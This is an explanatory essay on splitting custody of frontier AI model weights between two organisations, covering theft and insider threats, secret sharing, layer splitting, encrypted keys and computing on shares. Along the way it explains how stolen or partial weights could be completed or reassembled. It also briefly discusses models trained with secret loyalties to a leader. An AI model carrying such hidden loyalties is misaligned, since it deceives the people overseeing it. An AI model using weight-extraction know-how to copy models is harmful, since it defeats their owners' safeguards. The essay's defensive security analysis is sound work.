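# Splitting custody of AI model weights between two providers: what non-collusion requires and where it fails

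## What split custody of model weights is, and the argument for it

Split custody is a proposed safeguard for powerful AI models. Two organisations, the custodians, each hold one part of a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The model runs only if both custodians participate. This is meant to prevent any single company, government or insider from rebuilding or using the model alone.

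### What the weights are, and why holding them is enough

A language model turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with its weights over many layers, and calculates a probability for each word or fragment of a word (a "token") that could come next. The code for these steps is short, and nearly everything the model learned is stored in the weights. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its day, fill terabytes of storage, according to a report on protecting model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

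Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5 for about 750,000 words. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of layers the weights fit into) and computers to run it on. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and adds that a thief might be able to infer it from them.

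The hardware needed to run a model is an obstacle for some people. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some models with public weights need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. Possession of the weights is therefore enough for anyone who can also get suitable servers, including states, companies and well-funded criminals.

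Possession of the weights also puts the model beyond its developer's control. A developer who keeps the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. The new holder can remove the safety training and pass the result on without the developer knowing. That paper is about weights a developer publishes on purpose, but the same applies to a stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall it. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. The reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

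### Who the single party might be

Security writing usually starts with outsiders, such as a criminal group looking for something to sell or a foreign intelligence service. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan defenses against an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

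An employee is already inside the defenses meant to keep outsiders out. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced stricter protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. In its policy for that level, Anthropic promised controls against basic insider risk but treated as out of scope sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, according to the policy text quoted in a critical forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

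A company's leaders can get its model weights without breaking in, because they control the servers, appoint the security staff and can demand any permission they lack.

A government may steal another country's models, but it has simpler ways to take models from companies at home. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a state can monitor a company and take it over by force or threat once it looks too powerful. In a much milder case in June 2026, a single order to a single holder led to two models being stopped, though not seized. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its newest models, offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). By the end of the month, the Commerce Department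 had reviewed the matter and lifted the restrictions, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

### Theft and unilateral deployment

These parties can do two quite different kinds of harm, and discussions of weight security often run them together.

Theft means that someone with no right to the weights gets a copy. Unilateral deployment means that one party, which may have authorised access to the facility, uses the model without the consent that the rules require. For example, a chief executive might tell staff to switch off a model's safeguards and use it for a private project. The chief executive would not have stolen anything, and the weights would never leave the data centre.

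The distinction matters because defences against theft can be worthless against unilateral deployment. One good defence against theft relies on the large size of the file. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying them out would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limit does nothing against the chief executive, who does not want to move the file. RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, and treats other misuse as a separate problem.

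Split custody appeals to people partly because it seems to prevent both theft and unauthorised deployment with one mechanism, but the second custodian has to do different things in each case. To stop a thief, it only has to keep its part secret. To stop an unauthorised deployment, it has to know what the first custodian is requesting, recognise that the request is improper, and refuse, perhaps against its own interests. A second custodian that stores its part securely but rarely examines requests would therefore protect well against theft but hardly at all against unauthorised deployment.

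### The case for dividing control

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), makes the fullest argument that nobody should control very powerful AI alone. Even dictators have long needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The report argues that AI that could replace these people would remove this check on power, and one person or a very small group could then seize a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI systems that outperform the top human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyber attack and political strategy.

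They identify three risk factors. First, AI systems that replace staff could be loyal to one leader, so that nobody in the chain of command would refuse an illegal order. Second, systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive might have a model trained to serve him covertly, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build, some of which might eventually run military equipment. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems, with millions of copies working for them, while everyone else has only weaker ones. They think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a seizure of power. They make no claim about how many such people would want to, and they think the most plausible offender starts with much more modest ambitions.

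Security must therefore be "robust to even the most senior insiders", which is an unusual demand. For models without safeguards, Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing access only through interfaces that log each use, or requiring several people to give permission. They also want contracts between companies and governments that let either side veto especially dangerous deployments, and access to the strongest capabilities for several independent parties. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power.

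Split custody extends this reasoning beyond permission rules inside a company. Those rules consist of software and policy, and the company's leaders can change both. They cannot so easily change what is on another organisation's servers. If that organisation holds numbers the model needs to run, its consent becomes a technical requirement for using the model, and replacing the first company's chief of security would not remove that requirement.

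Split custody bears most directly on the exclusive-access part of the Forethought worry. It does much less about secret loyalties, since a loyalty trained into the model before the weights are divided is still there when the two parts work together. To guard against later tampering, Davidson and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, which is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, store it in several safe places, and check the weights against it regularly. Split custody is also in some tension with their wish to spread access, because it gives the second organisation a veto but not a model of its own to use, and two custodians who agree with each other are still a very small group.

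A later Forethought piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), comes closest to proposing split custody. It sketches a multinational project to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful work. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to decrypt the weights. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half the data centres, and dividing the weights is meant to stop it from taking the finished system for itself.

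The author qualifies the proposal with "if technically feasible", describes the note as work in progress, and admits that bringing in more actors could make security harder. Once six founders have agreed and the weights are decrypted in an American data centre, splitting them no longer protects them, and a complete copy is within reach of the United States. The note's other safeguard, kill switches on the data centres for the leadership of every founder, would have to provide the protection at that point.

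*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives other reasons to share control of a model. Groups that pool data, computers or talent to build one may want to be sure of their share of the profits. A company might also share control with an outside body to prove that it is obeying a law, because the outside body would then know how and when the model is in use. Researchers call the general idea shared model governance. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, a 2018 DeepMind paper by Martic, Leike and colleagues, proposed dividing a model's parameters to achieve it.

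### Three arrangements that look similar

Many AI companies already require two people to approve access to their weights, but this is not split custody, because both people work for the same company. In the version that Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs it must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. This is a sensible defence against one rogue employee or one stolen password, but it does not constrain the company itself, which holds the complete weights and writes the rule.

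Storing a full backup copy with a third party is nearly the opposite of splitting custody. Businesses use such deposits, known as escrow, to keep operating if a supplier collapses. A full backup protects against loss, but it gives thieves a second place to steal the model from and lets a second party run it alone. Running the same model on several companies' clouds has a similar effect. The forum post that criticised Anthropic relied on this point, because it interpreted the company's promise of protection against corporate espionage as covering espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Under split custody where both parts are necessary, neither custodian can run the model alone, but loss is more likely because nobody has the model if either custodian loses its part.

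The third arrangement is encryption with one key holder. A company encrypts its weights, ships them to a customer's machines, and releases the key only after checking the hardware and software there. The decrypted model then runs inside an enclave, an area of the processor that the hardware shields even from the machine's operator. Fortanix's *How can enterprises deploy proprietary AI model on premises* describes a commercial version in which the model's provider keeps the keys. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* reports a demonstration for an owner who lends a model to an untrusted borrower. It calls the owner an "AI custodian", a confusing term here because the owner has the entire model and can use it freely. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a more recent scheme, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. Its public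 demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

All of these protect the owner from the borrower without protecting anyone from the owner. A variant would come close to split custody if the developer kept only the encrypted file, destroyed the original, and let an independent body hold the only key. Neither could then run the model alone, but only until the first decryption, after which the protection would depend entirely on the enclave.

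### What developers do today

As of December 2026, no public document shows a frontier developer dividing its weights between organisations. Developers do not publish all their security arrangements, so one could have tried this privately.

They do describe control within one firm. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation for weight access among more than 100 security controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic frontier company from published material. It assumes multi-party access for the most sensitive assets, as part of security that is meaningful but short of the maximum.

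The most ambitious plans lean towards keeping the weights in one place. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts them in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each within a single physical facility, with dual authorisation for critical operations and narrow limits on what can flow out. There is a good reason to concentrate them, since a large file in one guarded place is easier to defend than traffic between two sites. The draft does rely on independent parties for connections between facilities, where it calls for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that compromising one supplier is not enough to expose the traffic.

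Outside the frontier companies, work on split custody consists of research and marketing. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, built a system in which many participants train and run a model together while each processes only a portion of it. They tested it on models of roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and their participants are volunteers on an open network rather than two accountable institutions. A vendor, private.me, advertises a product that spreads a model's weights over three cloud providers so that any two can restore them. Its examples are banks and hospitals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) classes the main technical routes to shared control, including model splitting and computing on encrypted data, as unsolved problems.

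### The argument in five premises

The case for split custody rests on five premises. No single party can misuse the model if all five hold, but the failure of any one is enough to make misuse possible.

1. The misuse requires the weights or the ability to run them. This is true of a thief who wants a model without safeguards. It is false of a fraudster who gets what he needs from the ordinary paid service.

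2. One part is useless alone. A custodian must not be able to run its part as a weaker model, or to rebuild the missing part for much less than the cost of training from scratch.

3. The custodians can run the model without reassembling it. If the parts have to meet on one machine for each use, whoever controls that machine can take the whole, and the division protects only a model in storage.

4. The custodians do not combine their parts improperly. This is the non-collusion assumption. A secret deal would break it, and so would a common owner, supplier or authority with the power to direct both.

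5. No other copy or adequate substitute exists. Dividing one copy achieves nothing if a complete one survives elsewhere.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook because it concerns copies of the weights outside the arrangement. A developer that trains a model in the usual way has the complete weights when training ends, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Someone has to destroy all of these copies, and a different party has to be satisfied that they were destroyed.

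Substitutes are harder still to rule out. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading models with public weights were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A rival can also train its own model to imitate the divided model's outputs (distillation), or learn the methods used to build it and start afresh. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can sit on a few secured servers, whereas methods are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. These methods are valuable. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The value of dividing a model's weights therefore depends on how far ahead of the alternatives the model is, and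 for how long. For cyber attacks, the July estimate suggests that the lead may be only months.

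## How weights are divided, and what one part reveals

The case for split custody requires that one custodian's part be useless alone, and whether it is depends on how the weights are divided. A developer can turn every weight into two random-looking shares, give each custodian some of the model's layers in readable form, or encrypt the whole file and split only the key.

### Additive secret sharing

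A weight with the value 37 can be split between two custodians using arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of any result. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and gives it to custodian A. Custodian B gets the number that brings the total to 37, which is 55 because 82 + 55 = 137, and the last two digits of 137 are 37.

Custodian A holds 82 and wants to know the weight. If B holds 55, the weight is 37. If B holds 56, it is 38, and if B holds 18, it is 0. Each of the 100 possible weights corresponds to exactly one possible share for B. The developer drew 82 without regard to the weight, so it gives A no reason to prefer one weight to another. B can't rule out any weight either, because its 55 depends on both the weight and a random number that could have been anything.

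A's share does not change how likely A should consider any possible set of weights. A may know from studying other models that weights cluster around zero, but it would know this without the share. Faster computers do not help, because every possible set of weights is consistent with the share.

The same method works for a real model with a larger modulus. In *SecFormer* (2024), a method for running language models on shares, the two shares of a secret number x are random numbers whose sum modulo L is x, and L is very large. Weights are usually fractions, so they must first be converted to whole numbers. This is easy if the weights only need to be stored, because the 16 binary digits of a 16-bit weight can be read as a whole number from 0 to 65,535 and shared modulo 65,536. Each share takes up as much space as the original weight.

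The guarantee holds only if the developer divides every version of the model with fresh, truly random numbers. Suppose an update raises the weight from 37 to 41, and the developer divides the new version with the old random number, 82. B's share goes from 55 to 59, so B learns that the weight rose by 4. A model with a trillion weights needs a trillion random numbers for each version, so a developer might use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. Secrecy then depends on the assumption that predicting the generator's output is too hard to compute, and the main advantage of secret sharing is that it doesn't need such an assumption.

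A custodian can also alter the weights without being able to read them. If A changes its number from 82 to 83, the rebuilt weight is 38 instead of 37. A digital fingerprint of the weights, of the kind Davidson and colleagues recommend, would expose the change, but only after someone had rebuilt the model.

Threshold schemes, in which any t of n shares are enough to rebuild the model, reduce the risk that losing one share means losing the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard scheme in 1979. In a two-of-three version, the developer chooses a straight line whose height at position 0 is the secret and gives each of three custodians one point on it. With a secret of 37 and a random slope of 20, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 57, 77 and 97. The arithmetic is modulo 101 because the scheme needs a prime modulus. Two custodians who compare 57 and 77 can see that the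 line rises by 20 per step, and subtract 20 from 57 to get 37. One custodian alone can draw a line from its point to any possible secret, so that point doesn't reveal the secret. However, any of three pairs of custodians can collude to rebuild the model, whereas a split between two providers has only one such pair.

### Refreshing the shares

Suppose a thief copies A's share in March and B's share in September. If the shares haven't changed in between, the thief can combine them to recover the whole model. The custodians can prevent this by periodically changing their shares without changing the weights.

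A draws another random number, say 10, and sends it to B. A adds 10 to its share and B subtracts 10, so 82 and 55 become 92 and 45. The sum is still 137, so the weight is still 37. Both custodians then delete their old shares and the number 10. The thief, who has the old 82 and the new 45, adds them and gets 127, which gives a weight of 27 instead of 37. He cannot correct the error because it equals the random number, which could have been anything from 0 to 99. Each of the 100 possible weights is therefore as likely as before. Cryptographers call a regular schedule of such changes proactive secret sharing.

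Refreshing protects against outsiders who break into one organisation and later into the other, but it has limits. Old shares have to be deleted thoroughly, because one left on a forgotten backup tape can still be combined with the other custodian's old share. A thief who intercepts the refresh number can bring an old share up to date. Refreshing also doesn't stop a thief who is inside both organisations at once from adding the current shares, or the two custodians from cooperating to do the same at any time.

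### Layer splitting and model completion

Computing on shares is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so Martic and colleagues looked for a less demanding way for two or more parties to train a model together, with each having to consent to every use of it, both in training and afterwards. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, both in readable form, and neither sends weights to the other. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob, who runs them through his layers to get the model's output. During training, Bob also compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts his weights, and sends back the numbers Alice needs to adjust hers.

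Alice cannot run the model without Bob. But the weights in her layer are real ones, and she can try to train a replacement for his. Martic and colleagues named this problem model completion. They assume a strong attacker, who has all the training data (or, for a model that plays games, the game itself) and every weight except the missing ones. The hardness of completion is the cost of retraining as a fraction of the cost of the original training:

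hardness(α) = the lowest expected value, over all retraining methods, of (retraining steps to reach level α) ÷ (original training steps to reach level α)

Here α is the fraction of the original training progress that the attacker wants to recover. At 0 the model performs like an untrained one, and at 1 it matches the best performance of the original training. Hardness lies between 0 and 1, since an attacker can always discard the stolen part and train from scratch. It compares the training steps the attacker needs to reach level α with the steps the original model took to reach that same level. A hardness of 10 percent at half performance therefore means the attacker needs a tenth of the steps that the original model took to get halfway, which is an even smaller fraction of the steps in the full training run.

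To measure hardness, the researchers trained each model, reset one part of it to random values, and counted the training steps it took to recover. Two of the models, AlexNet (eight layers) and ResNet50 (fifty layers), classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The rest were agents that learned by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, and IMPALA learned 28 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. The table gives the median amount of retraining needed when all the weights could change, both known and missing. Each range covers the different parts the researchers reset.

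| Model | Cost to regain full performance | Cost to regain half the progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–92% | 7–100% |
| Rainbow | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 28–62% |

Martic and colleagues put full recovery at about 40 percent of the original training compute in many settings. An attacker needs far less to partially recover the image models. When the researchers reset ResNet50's first layer and trained only that layer, the model regained 90 percent of its progress with 2 percent of the original compute.

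The agents were harder to complete, probably because a damaged agent plays badly and has to get back to situations worth learning from. Rainbow normally stores a record of its recent games. The 70 percent in the table is for retraining after the researchers erased that record. When they left the record intact, the figure fell to between 39 and 52 percent. This weakens the case for layer splitting, because a custodian that helps run a model every day can also keep a record. It can save the activations that cross the boundary, and perhaps the model's outputs, and use them to train the missing part. The attacker in the 2018 experiments on image models had no such record.

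The number of missing weights barely mattered. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and its largest has 16.8 million, yet hardness was about 40 percent when either one was reset. The researchers also built a small AlexNet with 7.5 million weights and a large one with 55 million, and found no significant difference in hardness. Holding half of the file therefore does not necessarily provide half of the security. The kind of layer and its position mattered more. In A3C, hardness was 92 percent for the first layer and only 11 percent for one of the output layers.

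All these figures are upper bounds, because the definition refers to the fastest possible retraining method and nobody can try them all. Martic and colleagues tried four: retraining everything together, training only the missing part, giving the missing part extra capacity, and starting it from random values chosen differently. A faster method would lower the figures, and the researchers thought it likely that much faster ones exist. A custodian would like to know that completing the model takes at least some amount of training, but the experiments show only that it takes at most 40 percent or so.

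The retraining schedule is another reason to think the AlexNet figures are too high. Reaching the 90 percent level took exactly half of the original training in every run, whichever layer the researchers reset. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, at fixed points. The original schedule first lowered it after 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining schedule after 30,000. The one-half result therefore seems to reflect the schedule more than the missing layer, and an attacker who lowered the rate sooner might well have finished sooner.

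It is uncertain how far these results apply to a frontier language model. The largest model in the table is tiny by current standards, and none is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Like ResNet50, though, transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that each layer adjusts its input instead of replacing it. Martic and colleagues suggest that this spreads what the network has learned across its layers, and ResNet50 did take less compute to complete than AlexNet at the lower levels. But they removed only one part at a time. A custodian with half the layers would have to replace the other half, which is presumably harder.

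If the 40 percent did apply to GPT-4, which RAND estimated cost $78 million to train, completing it would cost about $31 million, plus the effort of getting the training data. That would deter most criminals but few states or rival companies. Martic and colleagues mention that developers could design models to be hard to complete, and could search for such designs automatically because a computer can measure the difficulty without human help. They also warn against giving each party some of the weights in every layer. They expect such models to be easy to complete, because networks can learn to work well despite scattered missing weights.

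### Making stolen layers go out of date

Layer splitting has its own version of share refresh. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research designed it for their volunteer network, where each participant runs one stage, a block of consecutive layers. They worried that a participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names, collecting a different stage each time.

In a simplified example, each half of the model is a single multiplication. A's half multiplies its input by 6 and B's half multiplies by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. A then doubles its number to 12 and B halves its own to 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. Next time, A multiplies its number by 4 and B divides its own by 4, which gives 48 and 0.625 and again makes 30. A thief who copied A's 12 before this second change and B's 0.625 after it has a model that multiplies by 7.5.

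In a real model, the factor is a matrix that has an inverse, filled with a large grid of random numbers. One participant multiplies the last weights of its stage by the matrix, the next multiplies the first weights of its own stage by the inverse, and both then discard the matrix. Someone who takes part in a round knows that round's matrix and could use it to convert a stage from the previous round, so the system makes anyone who rejoins wait two rounds. In a transformer, the skip connections tie every stage to the matrices at both of its edges. A thief then has to collect all the stages within three consecutive rounds, which is very unlikely for someone who controls only a small fraction of the network.

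The scheme adds little overhead while running. With a new matrix every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues measured 3 percent more latency, 0.1 percent more network traffic and 10 percent more memory use on the graphics processors. The models predicted text as well after 10,000 matrix changes as before, as long as the participants kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk. Without that copy, rounding errors built up and eventually ruined models running at low precision. All these tests were simulations on one machine, so real network delays could change the figures.

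They then simulated a theft by assembling Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, from layers with mismatched matrices and trying to repair it with further training. Before the repair, it predicted text no better than an untrained model. Bringing it to a fixed level of accuracy took at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to reach that level from scratch. As with the 40 percent figure for AlexNet, a better repair method might need less.

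With only two custodians, I would expect the protection to be weaker, for two reasons.

The test model had a mismatch at every layer, but a model divided between two custodians has only one boundary, so it should take much less work to repair. Long and colleagues also describe a shortcut that makes the repair almost effortless. Anyone who can compare the activations for the same input before and after the changes can calculate the missing matrix with ordinary algebra. They consider this impractical in their network and easy to prevent.

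It looks more practical against two custodians. A thief with an old copy of A's half can run any text through it on his own computer. If he later breaks into B, he can send the same text to the service as an ordinary customer and record what B receives from A. Llama 3.2 1B passes on 2,048 numbers for each token, so a few thousand tokens would probably be enough. Refreshed secret shares don't have this weakness.

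At best, the method only stops parts from different times from fitting together. Parts from the same time must fit for the model to work, so two custodians who pool their current halves immediately have the complete model, with no repairs needed. Long and colleagues assume that no attacker ever holds all the current stages. This is reasonable with many volunteers, but with two custodians it amounts to assuming non-collusion.

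### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

A developer can avoid dividing terabytes of data by encrypting the weights and dividing only the key. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. Its longest key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The developer splits the key by additive sharing, as with the 37 but with a far larger modulus, and gives each custodian a 32-byte share. Either custodian, both, or someone else can hold the encrypted file.

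One share reveals nothing about the key, but the encrypted file contains the weights, and only the difficulty of breaking the cipher protects them. Someone with the file could in principle try every key and would recognise the right one, because only that key produces a working model. There are about 10^77 keys, far too many to try, but a flaw in the cipher might provide a shortcut. Additive sharing of the weights themselves doesn't depend on a computation being hard, because a thief who tries every possible second share with the 82 gets every possible weight and cannot tell which is right.

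Martic and colleagues draw the same contrast between two ways of computing on hidden numbers. Homomorphic encryption works on encrypted numbers directly, and its security depends on how hard certain well-studied mathematical problems are. Secure multi-party computation works on shares and can be secure against unlimited computing power, as long as the parties do not collude. They state this guarantee for three or more parties, although two are enough for storage.

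Trust in such hard problems was tested on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods that internet traffic relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves, and nobody introduced them later by mistake. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

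Outsiders had already drawn some conclusions from a warning that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the agency's list of suspect algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, offers a similar reading, that some elliptic curves no longer seem strong enough but the older RSA method is still acceptable.

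Elliptic curves and RSA are public-key methods, used to agree on a key over an open line or to sign messages. To encrypt terabytes of weights, a developer would instead use AES, which is not on the NSA list that Valsorda quotes. AI has made some progress against AES as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack works on seven rounds of AES-128. The full version has ten, and the result does not affect encryption in actual use.

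The December findings matter more for the delivery of the parts. If key shares or weight shares travel to the custodians over a connection that relies on a weak elliptic curve, an eavesdropper can record the traffic now and decrypt it later. Someone who recorded both deliveries could then add up the shares, and the perfect secrecy of additive sharing would not protect them. The developer can avoid this by encrypting the connection with a post-quantum method or by sending disks by courier. Refresh numbers need the same protection.

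According to SMBlog, the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Model weights need protection for less time because a model's lead over its rivals is far shorter. If a cipher fails in 2050, it would expose an obsolete model.

Theft of the key is a more immediate danger. Refreshing the key shares requires the custodians to exchange only 32 bytes, but it does not change the key itself. A thief who gets both shares from the same period can decrypt every copy of the file encrypted with that key. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key does not help if the thief already has a copy of the old file.

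### Storage for a trillion weights

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per weight, and the figures below are calculated from that size. Shares used for computation take up more space than shares used for storage. *SecFormer* gives a message size of 256 bits for one multiplication, which corresponds to 64-bit shares, because in the usual method two servers each send two 64-bit numbers.

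| Method | Each custodian holds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Additive sharing, storage only | 2 TB | 4 TB |
| Additive sharing, 64-bit shares for computation | 8 TB | 16 TB |
| Layer splitting, half the weights each | 1 TB | 2 TB |
| Layer splitting with changing matrices, 32-bit copy on disk | 2 TB, plus extra matrices | over 4 TB |
| Encrypted weights, split key | 32 bytes, plus 2 TB if it stores the file | 2 TB for one copy, 4 TB for two |

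None of these totals is a serious expense for a company that trains frontier models. Size matters more for how easily a thief can steal a part. Under the transfer limit in the earlier example, a 2 TB share takes 23 days to copy out. If the custodians refresh their shares often, the thief has to be inside both organisations at the same time and copy matching entries from each. A key share, however, is short enough to write on a slip of paper, so no limit on data transfer will prevent its theft.

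The same limit also slows the custodians. To refresh additive shares of the whole model, one of them has to send the other 2 TB of random numbers, which would take just as long. They could instead send a short seed that both sides expand into the random numbers, but their security would then again depend on a computational problem being hard to solve.

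## Running a divided model without putting it back together

Two custodians can easily store their shares separately, but running the model is harder because producing each token requires computing with the weights. If B sends its share to A whenever a customer wants an answer, A has the complete model after the first request, and B cannot check that A deleted it. Combining the shares on a third machine would give the complete model to whoever controls that machine, and a busy service would keep it in memory there all day.

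The custodians can instead compute on the shares, pass activations between two sets of layers, or join the parts inside an enclave. Computing on shares keeps the weights hidden from everyone, but nobody has published a run on a model anywhere near frontier size. Passing activations is fast enough to use, but each custodian can read the layers it holds. Enclaves slow the model down only slightly, but the whole model exists inside the chips. Strictly speaking, premise 3 therefore fails, and security depends on trusting the hardware instead.

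### Adding and multiplying on shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets the custodians calculate with their shares without showing them to each other. For example, suppose a weight is 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. If A holds 10 and B holds 4, their shares add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 3.

The custodians can do some calculations without communicating. To double the weight, each custodian doubles its own share, giving 9 and 8, which add up to 17, or 6 modulo 11. Multiplying a secret by any other public number works the same way. To add two secrets, each custodian adds its shares of them.

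This makes MPC much more efficient when the weights are public and only the customer's input is secret. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which each server runs the layers with public weights on its own graphics processor, without exchanging messages. Split custody can't use this shortcut because the weights must stay secret.

Letting both custodians see the activations would bring back the shortcut, but it would also let them work out the weights. A custodian who sees 4 go into a multiplication and 12 come out knows that the weight is 3. A real layer mixes thousands of inputs, so one observation isn't enough, but a custodian with a few thousand can solve for the weights using ordinary algebra. The activations inside the model therefore have to stay hidden too, even if the customer doesn't care about privacy.

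The custodians have to multiply two secrets, say the weight w = 3 and an activation x = 4. To do this, they need a triple prepared in advance: two random numbers and their product. Here the triple is a = 5, b = 6 and c = 8, since 5 × 6 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11. Each custodian has a share of each of the five numbers but knows none of the numbers themselves.

| Secret | Value | A's share | B's share |
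|---|---|---|---|
| w (weight) | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| x (activation) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| a | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| c = a × b | 8 | 1 | 7 |

1. Each custodian subtracts its share of a from its share of w. A gets 8 and B gets 1. They exchange these results and add them, so both now know that w − a = 9.

2. They do the same with x and b. A gets 6 and B gets 3, so both know that x − b = 9 as well.

3. Since w is a + 9 and x is b + 9, the product w × x equals (a + 9) × (b + 9), which is c + 9b + 9a + 81. The custodians have shares of c, b and a, and 9 and 81 are public, so each can do the rest alone. A calculates 1 + 9 + 18 + 81 = 109, or 10. B leaves out the 81, which only one of them should add, and gets 7 + 45 + 27 = 79, or 2.

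4. Their new shares, 10 and 2, add up to 12, or 1. That is the right answer, because 3 × 4 is also 12.

Neither custodian can work out the weight from the exchanged 9, for the same reason that neither can work it out from a single share. As with shares, the random numbers have to be fresh each time, so each triple can be used only once.

In a real model the five numbers are large grids of numbers, and the custodians open all the differences for a layer in one exchange. They also have to rescale the products. If 1.5 is stored as 150 and 2.5 as 250, the product is 37,500, but 3.75 should be stored as 375. Correcting this means dividing the shares by 100, which takes another exchange. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) reports that a layer takes about three times as much multiplication work this way as it does on readable numbers. In the paper's tests, these layers took up 36 to 51 percent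 of the running time.

### Comparisons and one-time keys

A model also has to compare numbers, for example to find the largest of several scores. Addition and multiplication are poorly suited to this, so the fastest current systems use function secret sharing, which is easiest to understand as a table of answers.

Suppose the custodians need to compute whether a hidden value x is greater than 2, and x is 4. Beforehand, someone chose a random mask, 9, and listed the answers for all 11 possible values of x, shifting each one 9 places and wrapping around at the end of the list. They then split every answer into two random-looking shares and gave each custodian one list of shares. The custodians now reveal x + 9, which is 13 and wraps around to 2. Each looks up position 2 in its own list. The two entries add up to the answer for x = 4, but neither custodian learns x or the answer.

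The list would be impossibly long for the 64-bit numbers in real systems, so each custodian gets a short key that can generate any entry. The keys work only once, for the same reason a triple does, so a language model needs fresh keys for each of the huge number of comparisons it makes.

### Who makes the triples and keys

The simplest solution is a dealer, a separate party that generates the random numbers and sends each custodian its shares. Neither custodian can do this job. If A made the triple, it would know that a is 5. Once the custodians opened the difference of 9, A could add 5 and 9 to get 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and so learn that the weight is 3.

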